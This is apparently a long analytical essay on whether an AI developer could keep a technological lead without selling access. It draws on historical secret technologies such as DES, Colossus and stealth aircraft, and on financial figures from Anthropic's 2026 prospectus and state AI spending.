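The key cancels out, so the attacker knows exactly how the two inputs to the next step differ. That step uses lookup tables to scramble the bits, but some output differences occur more often than others. By following the most likely differences through all 16 rounds of the cipher, the attacker can work out the key. IBM reduced this unevenness by choosing tables in which, for any given input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible input pairs could produce the same output difference. Because of this and similar rules, the attack on DES needs more than 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the victim's key.

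IBM and the NSA agreed that explaining the design of DES would reveal differential cryptanalysis and weaken the American advantage over other countries. That advantage lasted about 16 years, from 1974 to 1990. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began to investigate the technique in 1988, and Sean Murphy published it in 1990. The 1974 date depends on the word of Coppersmith, who helped to design DES and admits to strong opinions about it. But the cipher itself is good evidence that its designers knew the technique, since its tables resist an attack that nobody outside IBM and the NSA was supposed to know.

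IBM sold products built on its discovery for years without revealing it. Customers could see the tables but not the theory behind them, although outsiders did reconstruct some of the design rules. For a developer that wants to sell and keep its lead, this is more encouraging than anything in the history of the atomic bomb. The precedent is weaker for AI because competitors can train a rival model on a model's output, while the output of DES could not be used to train a rival cryptographer.

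### Colossus

The British government also paid for Colossus, a series of electronic machines that Tommy Flowers and his team built at the Post Office's research station. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park used them on German teleprinter messages. The first began operating in December 1943, according to an account quoted in Randell (1980).

Germany never found out about Colossus, so the codebreakers kept their advantage until the war ended. The machine's lead in electronics lasted about two years. ENIAC, which the US Army funded, was calculating by the end of 1945, and the army showed it to the press in February 1946. Its design drew nothing from Colossus. The British government, meanwhile, had most of the Colossus machines dismantled and told their builders to keep their work secret.

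Historians of computing accept only a limited part of the popular belief that this silence deprived Britain of a computer industry. *Britain must not repeat the treatment of Tommy Flowers* (Richards, 2026), a newspaper column about the country's AI companies, repeats the claim and contrasts Colossus with ENIAC, which the Americans shared and developed.

Colossus was a poor starting point for a computer business. *Colossus and Programmability* (Haigh and Priestley, 2018) shows that the only mathematical operation it could carry out was counting. The paper attributes the common description of Colossus as a programmable computer partly to secrecy, which left people guessing about what it did. *Tommy Flowers*, a post by one of the two to a historians' mailing list, compares the machine to a configurable digital signal processor and adds that Flowers later insisted on analogue electronics for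 telephone exchanges. Flowers himself said that his refusal to use a computer there led to his downfall in the industry.

In a popular story, the Bank of England refused Flowers a loan to build another Colossus because it didn't believe such a machine could work. *Colossus and the lone genius*, another post to the list, asks why a central bank would have been lending to small businesses, and how many private customers a large codebreaking machine could have had.

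The expertise also spread, even though Colossus stayed secret. Max Newman, who had run the section that used Colossus, set up a computing laboratory at Manchester University, and The Open University's *The Bletchley Park connection* describes how he built on his wartime knowledge while hiding its source. On June 21, 1948, the laboratory ran the first program on an electronic computer that stored its programs in memory, as Copeland notes in *Colossus*. The Manchester firm Ferranti delivered a commercial version in February 1951, a few weeks before the first American UNIVAC. Britain therefore had an early computer industry, but it fell behind later, when American firms had a much larger home market and far more military money.

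Secrecy probably did some harm. Engineers outside Newman's circle couldn't learn from machines that had used well over a thousand valves reliably, and Flowers couldn't cite his best work. Public credit for the work took longer to arrive than computers did. The historian Brian Randell got official permission to investigate only in July 1975, according to *Ultra revelations*, and gave the first detailed public account the following year.

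### Stealth aircraft

In the mid-1970s the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, paid aircraft companies to design a plane that was hard to detect by radar. Lockheed's prototype, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977. The F-117 attack aircraft that followed was ready for combat in October 1983. The US Air Force, the only customer, flew it at night from a remote base in Nevada until November 1988, when the Air Force publicly acknowledged that the aircraft existed.

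The theory behind the F-117 had been public for years. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a book in Moscow on how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971, and Denys Overholser, a mathematician at Lockheed, used its equations in a program that calculated the radar echo of any shape made of flat panels. The F-117 has flat panels because the computers of the time couldn't handle curves. Northrop, which competed for the same contract, also produced a design with a tiny echo.

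Getting from the equations to a useful aircraft was much harder. The distance R at which a radar can detect an aircraft grows only with the fourth root of σ, the size of its echo:

*R ∝ σ^(1/4)*

Halving the echo therefore shortens the detection range by only 16%. Cutting the range from 200 kilometres to 20 requires an echo 10,000 times smaller, and at that level even gaps and rivets matter. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret aircraft division, later recalled that three screws sticking out slightly made a prototype show up on radar like a barn door. The factory had to meet such tolerances on every aircraft, and the ground crew had to restore them after every flight.

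No rival flew a stealth aircraft comparable to the F-117 for three decades. Russia's Su-57 first flew in January 2010 and China's J-20 a year later. The J-20 entered service around 2017, more than thirty years after the F-117. For most of that time the technology was not secret. Television viewers watched the F-117 bomb Baghdad in 1991, and Serbian forces shot one down in 1999 and displayed the wreckage. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber, sold design help to China, and a US court convicted him in 2010.

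Rivals may have needed much less than the thirty years they took, though. The Soviet Union put its effort into better air defences and then collapsed, and Russia had little money for new aircraft in the 1990s. China had to modernise its whole aircraft industry first. A rival that had given stealth the priority Stalin gave the bomb would surely have built a stealth aircraft sooner. The United States also kept building new stealth aircraft, the B-2, the F-22 and the F-35, so China was still behind when the J-20 arrived.

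### What separates long leads from short ones

| Technology | Who paid | Who used it | Lead | Time kept secret | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US government | US armed forces | 4 years | 3 years | Soviet crash programme, helped by spies |
| Public-key cryptography | UK government | Nobody | 2 to 6 years | 23 to 27 years | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, with NSA advice | Designers of DES | 16 years | About 20 years | Independent discovery |
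| Colossus | UK government | Bletchley Park | 2 years | About 30 years | Independent American project |
| Stealth aircraft | US government | US Air Force | Over 30 years | 11 years | Russian and Chinese development |

The secrecy column gives the time until the owner publicly acknowledged its discovery or machine, even if outsiders had already found the same thing independently. Secrecy does not seem to be what kept leaders ahead. Britain kept its secrets longest but had some of the shortest leads in the table, and the longest lead belonged to an aircraft whose makers had taken their theory from the enemy.

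A rival has to find out how something works and then build it. Suppose that n teams are looking for a method, that each has a chance r of finding it in any year, and that building the result takes B years. Then, roughly,

*Expected lead = 1/(n × r) + B*

If one team has a 5% chance of making a discovery each year, the discovery takes 20 years on average, but only two if ten such teams are searching. For a mathematical method B is close to zero, so the length of the lead depends almost entirely on how many people are looking. Key delivery was a nuisance for anyone who wanted secure communications, and academics were becoming interested in the problem. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, thought of agreeing on keys in public, independently of both GCHQ and Diffie and Hellman.

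Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longer partly because outside researchers had little to practise on. The best-known public cipher was DES, which IBM had strengthened against exactly this attack. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that a newer and weaker Japanese cipher, FEAL, motivated the first version of their attack. FEAL appeared in 1987, and they began work the following year. A secret can therefore look safe for more than a decade and then be lost almost at once when outsiders find an easier target to study.

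For the bomb and for stealth aircraft, building time (B) made up nearly the whole lead. Spies can give a rival the method and shorten the building to some extent, but the rival must still build its own uranium industry to make a bomb. Building time depends heavily on how much the rival will spend. The bomb needed much more industry than the F-117, yet the American lead in the bomb was far shorter because the Soviet Union put hundreds of thousands of people to work on it.

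The leader's own spending also matters. The United States followed its first stealth aircraft with better ones. GCHQ shelved its discovery of public-key cryptography and Britain scrapped most of its Colossus machines, so even a slow rival would have overtaken them. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) argues that the machine came from engineering capabilities the British state already had. On that view, the Post Office team was the asset worth keeping, and it needed to keep building new machines to stay ahead.

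An AI system involves both kinds. A training method can fit on a page, and many laboratories are looking for the same ones, so a secret method probably won't stay secret for long. The data centres and chips are more like the uranium plants. On this evidence, a developer that stays far ahead will do so mainly because rivals can't match its compute, an advantage it would have whether or not it sold access.

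### What the historical record leaves out

These cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only after it is clear that "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy". An agency that follows this rule discloses only leads that have expired, so short leads are overrepresented among the cases historians can study.

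The effect could be large. Suppose ten secret technologies date from the same year, five with a lead of 5 years and five with a lead of 40. After 25 years, only the first five would be publicly known. A historian would conclude that secret leads last 5 years, when the average across all ten is 22.5 years.

Even the known cases have uncertain dates. Times Higher Education also reports a claim by Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former NSA director, that the agency had discovered public-key cryptography. If the NSA discovered it before GCHQ did, the real lead was longer than the British documents suggest. Official accounts are not always reliable either. The NSA's 2021 tribute, *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, credits Ellis with the 1973 scheme that Ellis himself credits to Cocks.

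The undercount is probably worst for technologies that people can use without leaving a trace. Nobody could have dropped an atomic bomb in secret, and an air force can't fly an attack aircraft for long in a war unnoticed. But a codebreaker can read an enemy's messages for years without being noticed. An AI system that a company uses only for its own research would be almost as hard to see from outside, at least until its results began to show in products. The history of weapons may therefore be a poor guide to how long such a system could stay hidden.

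There is also a bias in the other direction, because all of these programmes worked and people remember them for that reason. Germany's secret, state-funded bomb project during the war never produced a lead. The US Navy spent billions of dollars on a stealth attack aircraft, the A-12, which the Defense Department cancelled in 1991 before it had flown. A government that funds secret work because some famous programmes succeeded is ignoring the ones that failed, many of which outsiders will never hear about.

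The state programmes were also easier to run without a market than most technologies would be, because each had one main user with a fixed need. The US Air Force wanted an aircraft that could get past Soviet radar, and it could test prototypes against real radars on its own ranges. It kept funding the work as long as the radars remained. Dependence on a single user hurt public-key cryptography. GCHQ wanted a cheaper way to deliver keys, found that the public-key method would cost more, and put it aside. Cocks told Chalkdust that hardly anyone outside government was interested in cryptography then, and that he had not foreseen where the technology would go. By the mid-1980s, companies were selling it to other customers.

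## Could an AI company pay its bills without selling access?

Taxes funded the secret state programmes, but a private AI company has to find its money elsewhere. Until autumn 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much of that money came from customers. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must file with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its November amendments set out what the company earns, spends and has promised to pay over the next two decades.

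### What customers paid for

The research firm Sacra, in its company profile *Anthropic* (2026), collected the main figures from the amended filing. In billions of dollars, the first nine months of 2026 looked like this:

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Staff and other costs | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
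| Left over | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The last two rows follow from the profit margins that Anthropic reported after leaving out pay in shares and non-cash donations.

The official results look far worse, with Anthropic reporting a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of this loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic recorded it because notes it had issued, which convert into shares, had become more valuable. The charge used no cash, and over nine months Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

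Anthropic's third quarter was weaker than its second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute booked years ahead. Even so, customers were paying for all of Anthropic's research by the middle of 2026.

### Serving customers and building the next model

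Part of Anthropic's compute bill pays for running Claude to answer customers' questions, and that cost would disappear if Anthropic had no customers. The rest pays mainly for experiments and for training new models. Sales fund that spending, but the cost would remain if sales stopped.

Anthropic's filing lists $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026). Most of this went to research and development (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or 27% of the total (Herrera and Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026), which leaves $6.5 billion for everything else.

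Out of each dollar that customers paid, about 15 cents went to answering their requests, 40 cents to other compute, and 35 cents to staff and other costs, leaving 10 cents. If Anthropic had stopped selling access on January 1, it would have saved $2.4 billion by the end of June but lost $16.3 billion in revenue.

A year earlier, the company would have lost little by no longer selling access. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.2 billion, and serving customers must have cost about $1.0 billion, since Herrera and Kahn report that this cost rose by 135% over the following year.

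Epoch AI has estimates for the whole of 2025. It puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.5 billion, its compute for serving customers at $2.7 billion, its research compute at $4.1 billion and everything else, including staff, at $2.9 billion. After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic would have had $1.8 billion left towards the other $7.0 billion of its costs, or about a quarter. Investors paid the rest. (Epoch AI took these numbers from press reports of the company's own projections and calls them somewhat speculative, though the revenue figure is close to the $4.6 billion in the prospectus.)

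Two Chinese developers relied on investors even more. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $314 million and earned $53 million. Z.ai spent $312 million in six months and earned $27 million. Serving customers accounted for about a fifth of MiniMax's compute spending and a twentieth of Z.ai's.

These figures count against the claim that a commercial developer cannot pay for its next system without selling access. Anthropic built frontier models throughout 2025 mainly with outside funding. But it was also selling access, its revenue was growing very fast, and the sums were small compared with its later spending. Its compute bill for July to September 2026 alone was larger than all its spending in 2025.

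A leader may also need more research money than its followers. Epoch AI suggests that a company that can learn from the frontier should need fewer experiments for each model. MiniMax's spending fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, so the evidence is inconclusive.

The split of compute between serving and research is an estimate, because the same chips can do either job. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate their compute, which would at least let outsiders compare companies.

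### How long would the reserves last?

Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on September 30, a total of $131.9 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives $122 billion, from the earlier version of the prospectus, with accounts through June. Anthropic could also borrow $14.8 billion from existing credit lines, but lenders might not keep them open for a company with no income.

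The share sale in November added to this. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned to sell 801 million shares, and existing shareholders another 24 million, at $70 to $78 each. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the final sale was larger, at 980 million shares for $83 each. If existing shareholders sold no more than planned, the company sold about 956 million shares and raised roughly $79 billion before fees.

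*Reserves = 131.9 + 79.4 ≈ $211 billion*

Suppose Anthropic stopped all sales and its compute bill stayed at the April–June level of $5.6 billion a quarter, or $22.4 billion a year. The reserves would cover compute alone for more than nine years. Staff and other costs were another $3.8 billion a quarter, which brings the full bill to $37.6 billion a year.

*211 ÷ 37.6 ≈ 5.6 years*

That is a comfortable margin, but the cost estimate was already out of date by the autumn. At the July–September rate, total costs are about $58 billion a year and the reserves would last 3.7 years. Anthropic could reduce these costs by letting its short-term rentals lapse, but it could hardly drop its long contracts.

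Reporters totalled those contracts in different ways. Tully counted $630 billion, while Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gave a lower figure. Herrera and Kahn reached $750 billion by including chip leases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the November 10 amendment gives $900.9 billion for all purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of it for compute. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

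If Anthropic stops selling access and pays what it has promised, it will spend $70.7 billion on compute and about $15.2 billion on everything else in the first year.

*Left after 12 months = 211 − 70.7 − 15.2 ≈ $125 billion*

Committed payments total another $380.9 billion over the next 39 months, to the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is $9.8 billion a month, and other costs add $1.3 billion.

*125 ÷ (9.8 + 1.3) ≈ 11 months*

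The money would therefore run out after 23 months, around September 2028. If the payments climb steadily instead of staying level, it would last about three months longer. EconoTimes also mentions a separate $26 billion placement of shares alongside the public sale, which would add two or three months.

Anthropic could avoid some of these payments. Tully reports that 70% of the contracts by value are non-cancellable, so the company might be able to cancel the other 30%. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites one example, an agreement with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month that either side can end with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic could cancel 30% of every year's payments at once, its reserves would last about two and a half years. It might also rent spare capacity to another developer, though the most likely customers are its rivals.

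The answer differs so much between the frozen bill and the committed payments because Anthropic has contracted to buy far more compute than it used in spring 2026. It signed those contracts expecting to sell more each year. A developer that meant to keep its models in-house from the start could have signed smaller contracts, but it would then have less compute.

### What the customers' chips could do instead

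If Anthropic stopped selling access, it could give the chips that had served customers to its researchers instead of leaving them idle. The bill would be the same either way, so its reserves would last just as long, but research compute would rise from $6.5 billion to $8.9 billion per half-year, an increase of 37%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of what more compute is worth, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

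*Progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

With the same researchers, 37% more compute multiplies progress by 1.37^0.45, or about 1.15. On these figures, a leader that stops selling access would speed up to a pace of 1.15, rather than slow to 0.90 as the earlier examples assumed. It would slow down only later, when it could no longer pay for growth.

The gain could be larger if the chips ran more copies of Claude as researchers. Such AI-driven work took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The compute that serves customers would be enough to quadruple that work, which would also raise labour in the formula.

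But a one-off 37% gain doesn't last long in this industry. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A rival whose research compute triples every year adds 37% in three and a half months.

Suppose Anthropic starts six months ahead of such a rival, moves the chips serving its customers to research and then holds its compute bill at the April–June level. If the two begin at the same pace and neither adds researchers, the lead grows only slightly, then shrinks, and is gone after about 18 months. Anthropic would still have nearly three-quarters of its reserves.

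| With no sales | Compute bill | Reserves last |
|---|---|---|
| Bill frozen at the April–June level | $22 billion a year | 5.6 years |
| Bill frozen at the July–September level | $39 billion a year | 3.7 years |
| Committed payments | $71 billion, then about $117 billion a year | Just under 2 years |
| Customers' chips move to research, April–June bill | $22 billion a year | 5.6 years, with 37% more research compute |

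Without customers, Anthropic could survive for years, or it could keep buying compute at roughly its rivals' pace for about two years. Two years might be enough if its models were about to take over most of the research.

### Selling an older model

A company can also keep its best model to itself and sell the previous one, as Whitfill expected. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October. If selling only older models cut that in half, Anthropic would still take in $40 billion a year, and under the committed payments the reserves would last about 2.8 years instead of just under two.

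Keeping half its revenue would let Anthropic pay its bills for less than another year because its commitments are so large. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, committed payments and other costs average about $132 billion a year. Even if sales stayed at $80 billion, Anthropic would be drawing on its reserves throughout that period. Herrera and Kahn quote the company's summary: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

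It is hard to know whether half is a reasonable guess, but the third quarter provides a little evidence. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had slipped relative to its rivals' in practical quality, and customers disliked several of them. Revenue still rose 47% in three months, after rising 144% in the previous three. So a company whose models have slipped a little can keep growing, at least while the whole market is booming. But Anthropic had not withheld a much better model from those customers, and no rival was months ahead.

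Customers could also leave quickly. Usage-based charges bring in 79% of Anthropic's revenue, and many contracts let the customer cut back or cancel with little or no notice. Sacra finds that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them after each release. Anthropic has tried to keep customers by offering discounts to those who commit to minimum spending over several years. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which equaled about 1.5% of what it had itself promised to pay.

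Turning away only the worst customers costs much less than ending all sales of access. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its rules, which is around $2 billion over nine months. Not all of these customers were distillers, so blocking only distillation presumably costs less.

### Money that depends on expected sales

The reserves come from investors as much as from customers. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it raised before the share sale. A company that intended to stop selling access would have had to use far more.

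Investors seem to have valued Anthropic largely by its sales. They valued it at $183 billion in September 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May. Its annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $47 billion between December and the start of June. Mowshowitz notes that prediction markets lowered their estimate of its value by about 4% when it disclosed that growth had slowed in the third quarter, and that the drop was this small only because traders already expected bad news. Up to $20 billion of Amazon's promised investment in the company depends on commercial milestones.

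The companies that supply Anthropic's compute also have money at risk. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a financing company that bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stopped earning, the lenders would turn to Broadcom for repayment, and other suppliers would presumably ask for payment in advance.

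Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan's article on its revenue. All three supply it with compute, so stopping sales would take business away from the companies whose support it most needs. Google's share of the commitments alone is at least $121.3 billion.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the risk of reserving compute years before the revenue arrives. According to EconoTimes, he said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it could still pay for the compute if demand fell short. Ending sales entirely would leave revenue far below even that level.

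Investors might back a company that sold nothing if they expected a large enough eventual return, and some have funded laboratories without products. Anthropic's shareholders, however, invested in a company with $80 billion of annual sales. By direct calculation, it could pay its bills for about two years without selling access, but its suppliers and investors would react as soon as it announced that it was leaving the market.

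### What the prospectus says about holding back

Anthropic's legal form gives it unusual freedom to make decisions its shareholders dislike, such as keeping a model to itself. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the board, so outside shareholders could do little to stop such a decision.

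The filing doesn't suggest that Anthropic plans to leave the market, though. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. But in August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not intend to release one internal model, which was stronger than Mythos, while its development work continued.

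The prospectus gives much more prominence to using AI to improve AI. Mowshowitz calls this "closing the loop", describes it as the core of the business plan, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that Claude models write code and "increasingly perform our research". The November 2 amendment added that Anthropic "may imminently" reach the point that its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rijo found this wording among the risk factors, where companies list what might go wrong.

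How much a developer needs its customers depends partly on what is speeding up its research. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic was buying far more research compute over the same period. If METR is right, a company could keep much of its pace for a while without buying more chips, and two years of reserves might support a lot of progress. But if the share is as low as Tadepalli thinks, the pace depends heavily on compute that sales now pay for.

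The prospectus fits either view. Anthropic asks investors to fund research that its own models increasingly carry out, and it has ordered about $900 billion of compute. It would have little reason to buy so many chips if it expected AI researchers to replace them. But it also needs chips to serve customers, and it doesn't disclose how much of the future capacity is for research and how much is for customers.

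### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has a larger compute bill than Anthropic and less revenue to pay it with. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached more than $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion in August 2025, while Anthropic's was $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

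At August's rate, a full year of OpenAI's revenue would cover about four-fifths of that compute bill, leaving nothing for salaries, so the company needs outside money even while it sells access. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, by contrast, was 1.7 times its compute costs.

Outsiders don't have comparable accounts for OpenAI, so they can't work out its reserves, but it raised $122 billion in March. If it still had all of that and stopped selling access, the money would cover compute at the 2026 level for about two and a half years, or less than 18 months if compute spending tripled again in the second year. Both estimates are too high, because OpenAI has already spent some of the money and has thousands of staff to pay.

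## Who could pay for a frontier system that is never sold?

Anthropic and OpenAI rely on money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. A government could fund a frontier system from taxes instead, and a large company could use the profits of its other businesses. A few investors will also wait years for a product. Any of these funders could probably keep an AI laboratory open, but keeping it ahead is harder because its rivals' budgets grow with their sales.

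### AI spending and the great state projects

Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, calculated for the US Congress that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of national output in their peak years. The largest technology companies now each spend a larger share. According to Fortune in October 2026, Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The shares below assume that US output is about $32 trillion.

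| | Year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Peak year | 0.4% |
| Apollo | Peak year | 0.4% |
| All federal research and development | 1964 | Nearly 2% |
| Meta | 2026 | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | 2026 | 0.5% |
| Alphabet | 2026 | 0.6% |
| Amazon | 2026 | 0.7% |
| The four companies together | 2026 | 2.3% |

Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* quotes the 1964 figure from the economists Gruber and Johnson. The companies' shares somewhat overstate AI spending because they include warehouses, offices and data centres abroad. Even so, Meta alone is spending about the same share as the Manhattan Project did at its peak.

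The totals are just as lopsided. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the entire lunar effort at $28 billion, including the earlier Gemini flights and the robotic probes. Casey Dreier, who compiled the figures, calculated that the same share of the 2020 economy would be $717 billion. The economy has grown by about half since then, so today's equivalent is roughly $1.1 trillion. The four companies will spend that much in about 18 months, compared with 13 years for the United States.

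A government could not easily find such sums in its defence budget either. The four companies spend roughly three-quarters as much as the US military, whose budget is about $1 trillion, and about three times China's official defence budget, which was around $250 billion in 2025 (outside estimates are higher).

### How much of it a state would need

For a state that wanted one frontier system, the spending of a single frontier developer is a better guide to the cost than the spending of all four companies, whose data centres mostly serve other people's software, shops and searches. At its autumn rate, Anthropic was spending about $58 billion a year in total, including the cost of serving customers. That is less than 0.2% of US output, or half the share that the Manhattan Project took. The United States could clearly afford it, and so could China, though its economy is smaller.

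But the $58 billion bill would grow, because compute spending at the leading developers has been tripling or quadrupling each year. If the whole bill tripled each year, a state programme that cost $58 billion in its first year, or half a Manhattan Project, would cost $174 billion in its second and $522 billion in its third. The third-year bill would equal four Manhattan Projects and more than half the US defence budget.

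A state would also have trouble getting the chips. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said in a conference transcript published in March that a company can raise its spending only so much within a year, because data centres take time to build and parts arrive late (Alphabet, 2026). She added that Google's cloud business had ended several quarters with more demand than it could supply. A government starting from nothing would have to wait for its own data centres to be built or displace existing customers.

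Taking existing capacity would be much quicker and would save on construction. The Defense Production Act already lets the US government put its own orders ahead of a supplier's other customers. The government could pay to use privately financed data centres and move in within months. S&P Global (2026) reports that about 60% of Alphabet's planned spending for the year goes on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment, so a state that bought only the servers and used someone else's buildings would avoid up to two-fifths of the cost.

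This works well only once, because companies build data centres to earn money from them, and few would start another if the government might take it. Melissa Otto of S&P Global expects technology companies to spend $1.2 trillion on infrastructure in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). A government that scared them off and wanted the same capacity would have to pay more than its whole defence budget. It would do better to take a small part, pay well for it and leave the rest of the market alone.

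### What governments have actually proposed

The best-known American proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Congress would fund private AI, cloud and data centre companies through multiyear contracts, whereas the original Manhattan Project, under General Groves, relied on army officers and government-owned plants.

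Two programmes that President Trump announced also depend on companies. Stargate, which he presented at the White House in January 2025, is a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. Its initial backers were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX, and none of the $500 billion was tax money. The Genesis Mission, which he launched by executive order that November, directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data to train AI models for research. The order provided no new money and left funding to Congress.

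The Defense Department buys frontier AI directly, but on a small scale. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if it spent all $800 million in one year, that would be about a thousandth of what the four big technology companies are investing in 2026.

China's government puts in more of its own money, mostly by buying stakes in companies. In May 2024 the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors set up a third chip fund, of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) followed in January 2025. Two months later officials announced a venture fund meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) from state and private sources over 20 years, for AI and several other technologies.

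Those are large sums for start-ups, but the AI fund would not have covered Anthropic's compute bill for July to September 2026. The money also goes to companies that sell products or publish their models. In these programmes, neither government pays for a frontier developer that works for the state alone. Both subsidise commercial developers and expect customers to cover most of the costs.

### Would a state keep paying?

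A technology lead is awkward for a government to fund because the work of keeping it never ends. Stine argues that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had the advantages of a specific goal and a government that would use the result itself. The Manhattan Project met its goal once it had a working bomb, but a government trying to stay six months ahead of a rival would have to succeed again every year.

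Government funding for such a system might not last. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and then fell quickly. In its 1973 budget proposal, quoted by the Planetary Society, NASA stated that the programme had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required." By then the Soviet Union had lost the race and Congress had other uses for the money.

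Stine's third case, less famous and perhaps more relevant, is US energy research after the oil embargo of 1973. The government raised its spending to about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, as much as Apollo's average. Oil prices then fell, and so did the funding. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress had created in 1980 to back projects too risky for private companies, closed in 1986. Spending rose and fell quickly in all three cases.

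A government afraid of a rival's AI might well pay for longer, as the United States did for nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft. The Manhattan Project also shows how little scrutiny such spending can receive. It was originally estimated at $148 million and cost $2.2 billion, yet in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what Stine calls essentially a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about it. The project took only 1% of federal spending in its peak year because the war had made the rest of the budget so large. A project that took the same share of national output in 2026 would be nearly 2% of federal spending and harder to hide.

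### Advertising pays for a laboratory, but not for the whole build-out

Alphabet comes closest to the rich company in the original argument. It earns most of its profit from advertising on Google Search, YouTube and other sites, and spends part of it on AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Google Services, the division that includes these businesses, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion from July to September 2026. At that rate, it would make about $157 billion a year before tax, enough to pay for a laboratory as expensive as Anthropic nearly three times over without any AI customers.

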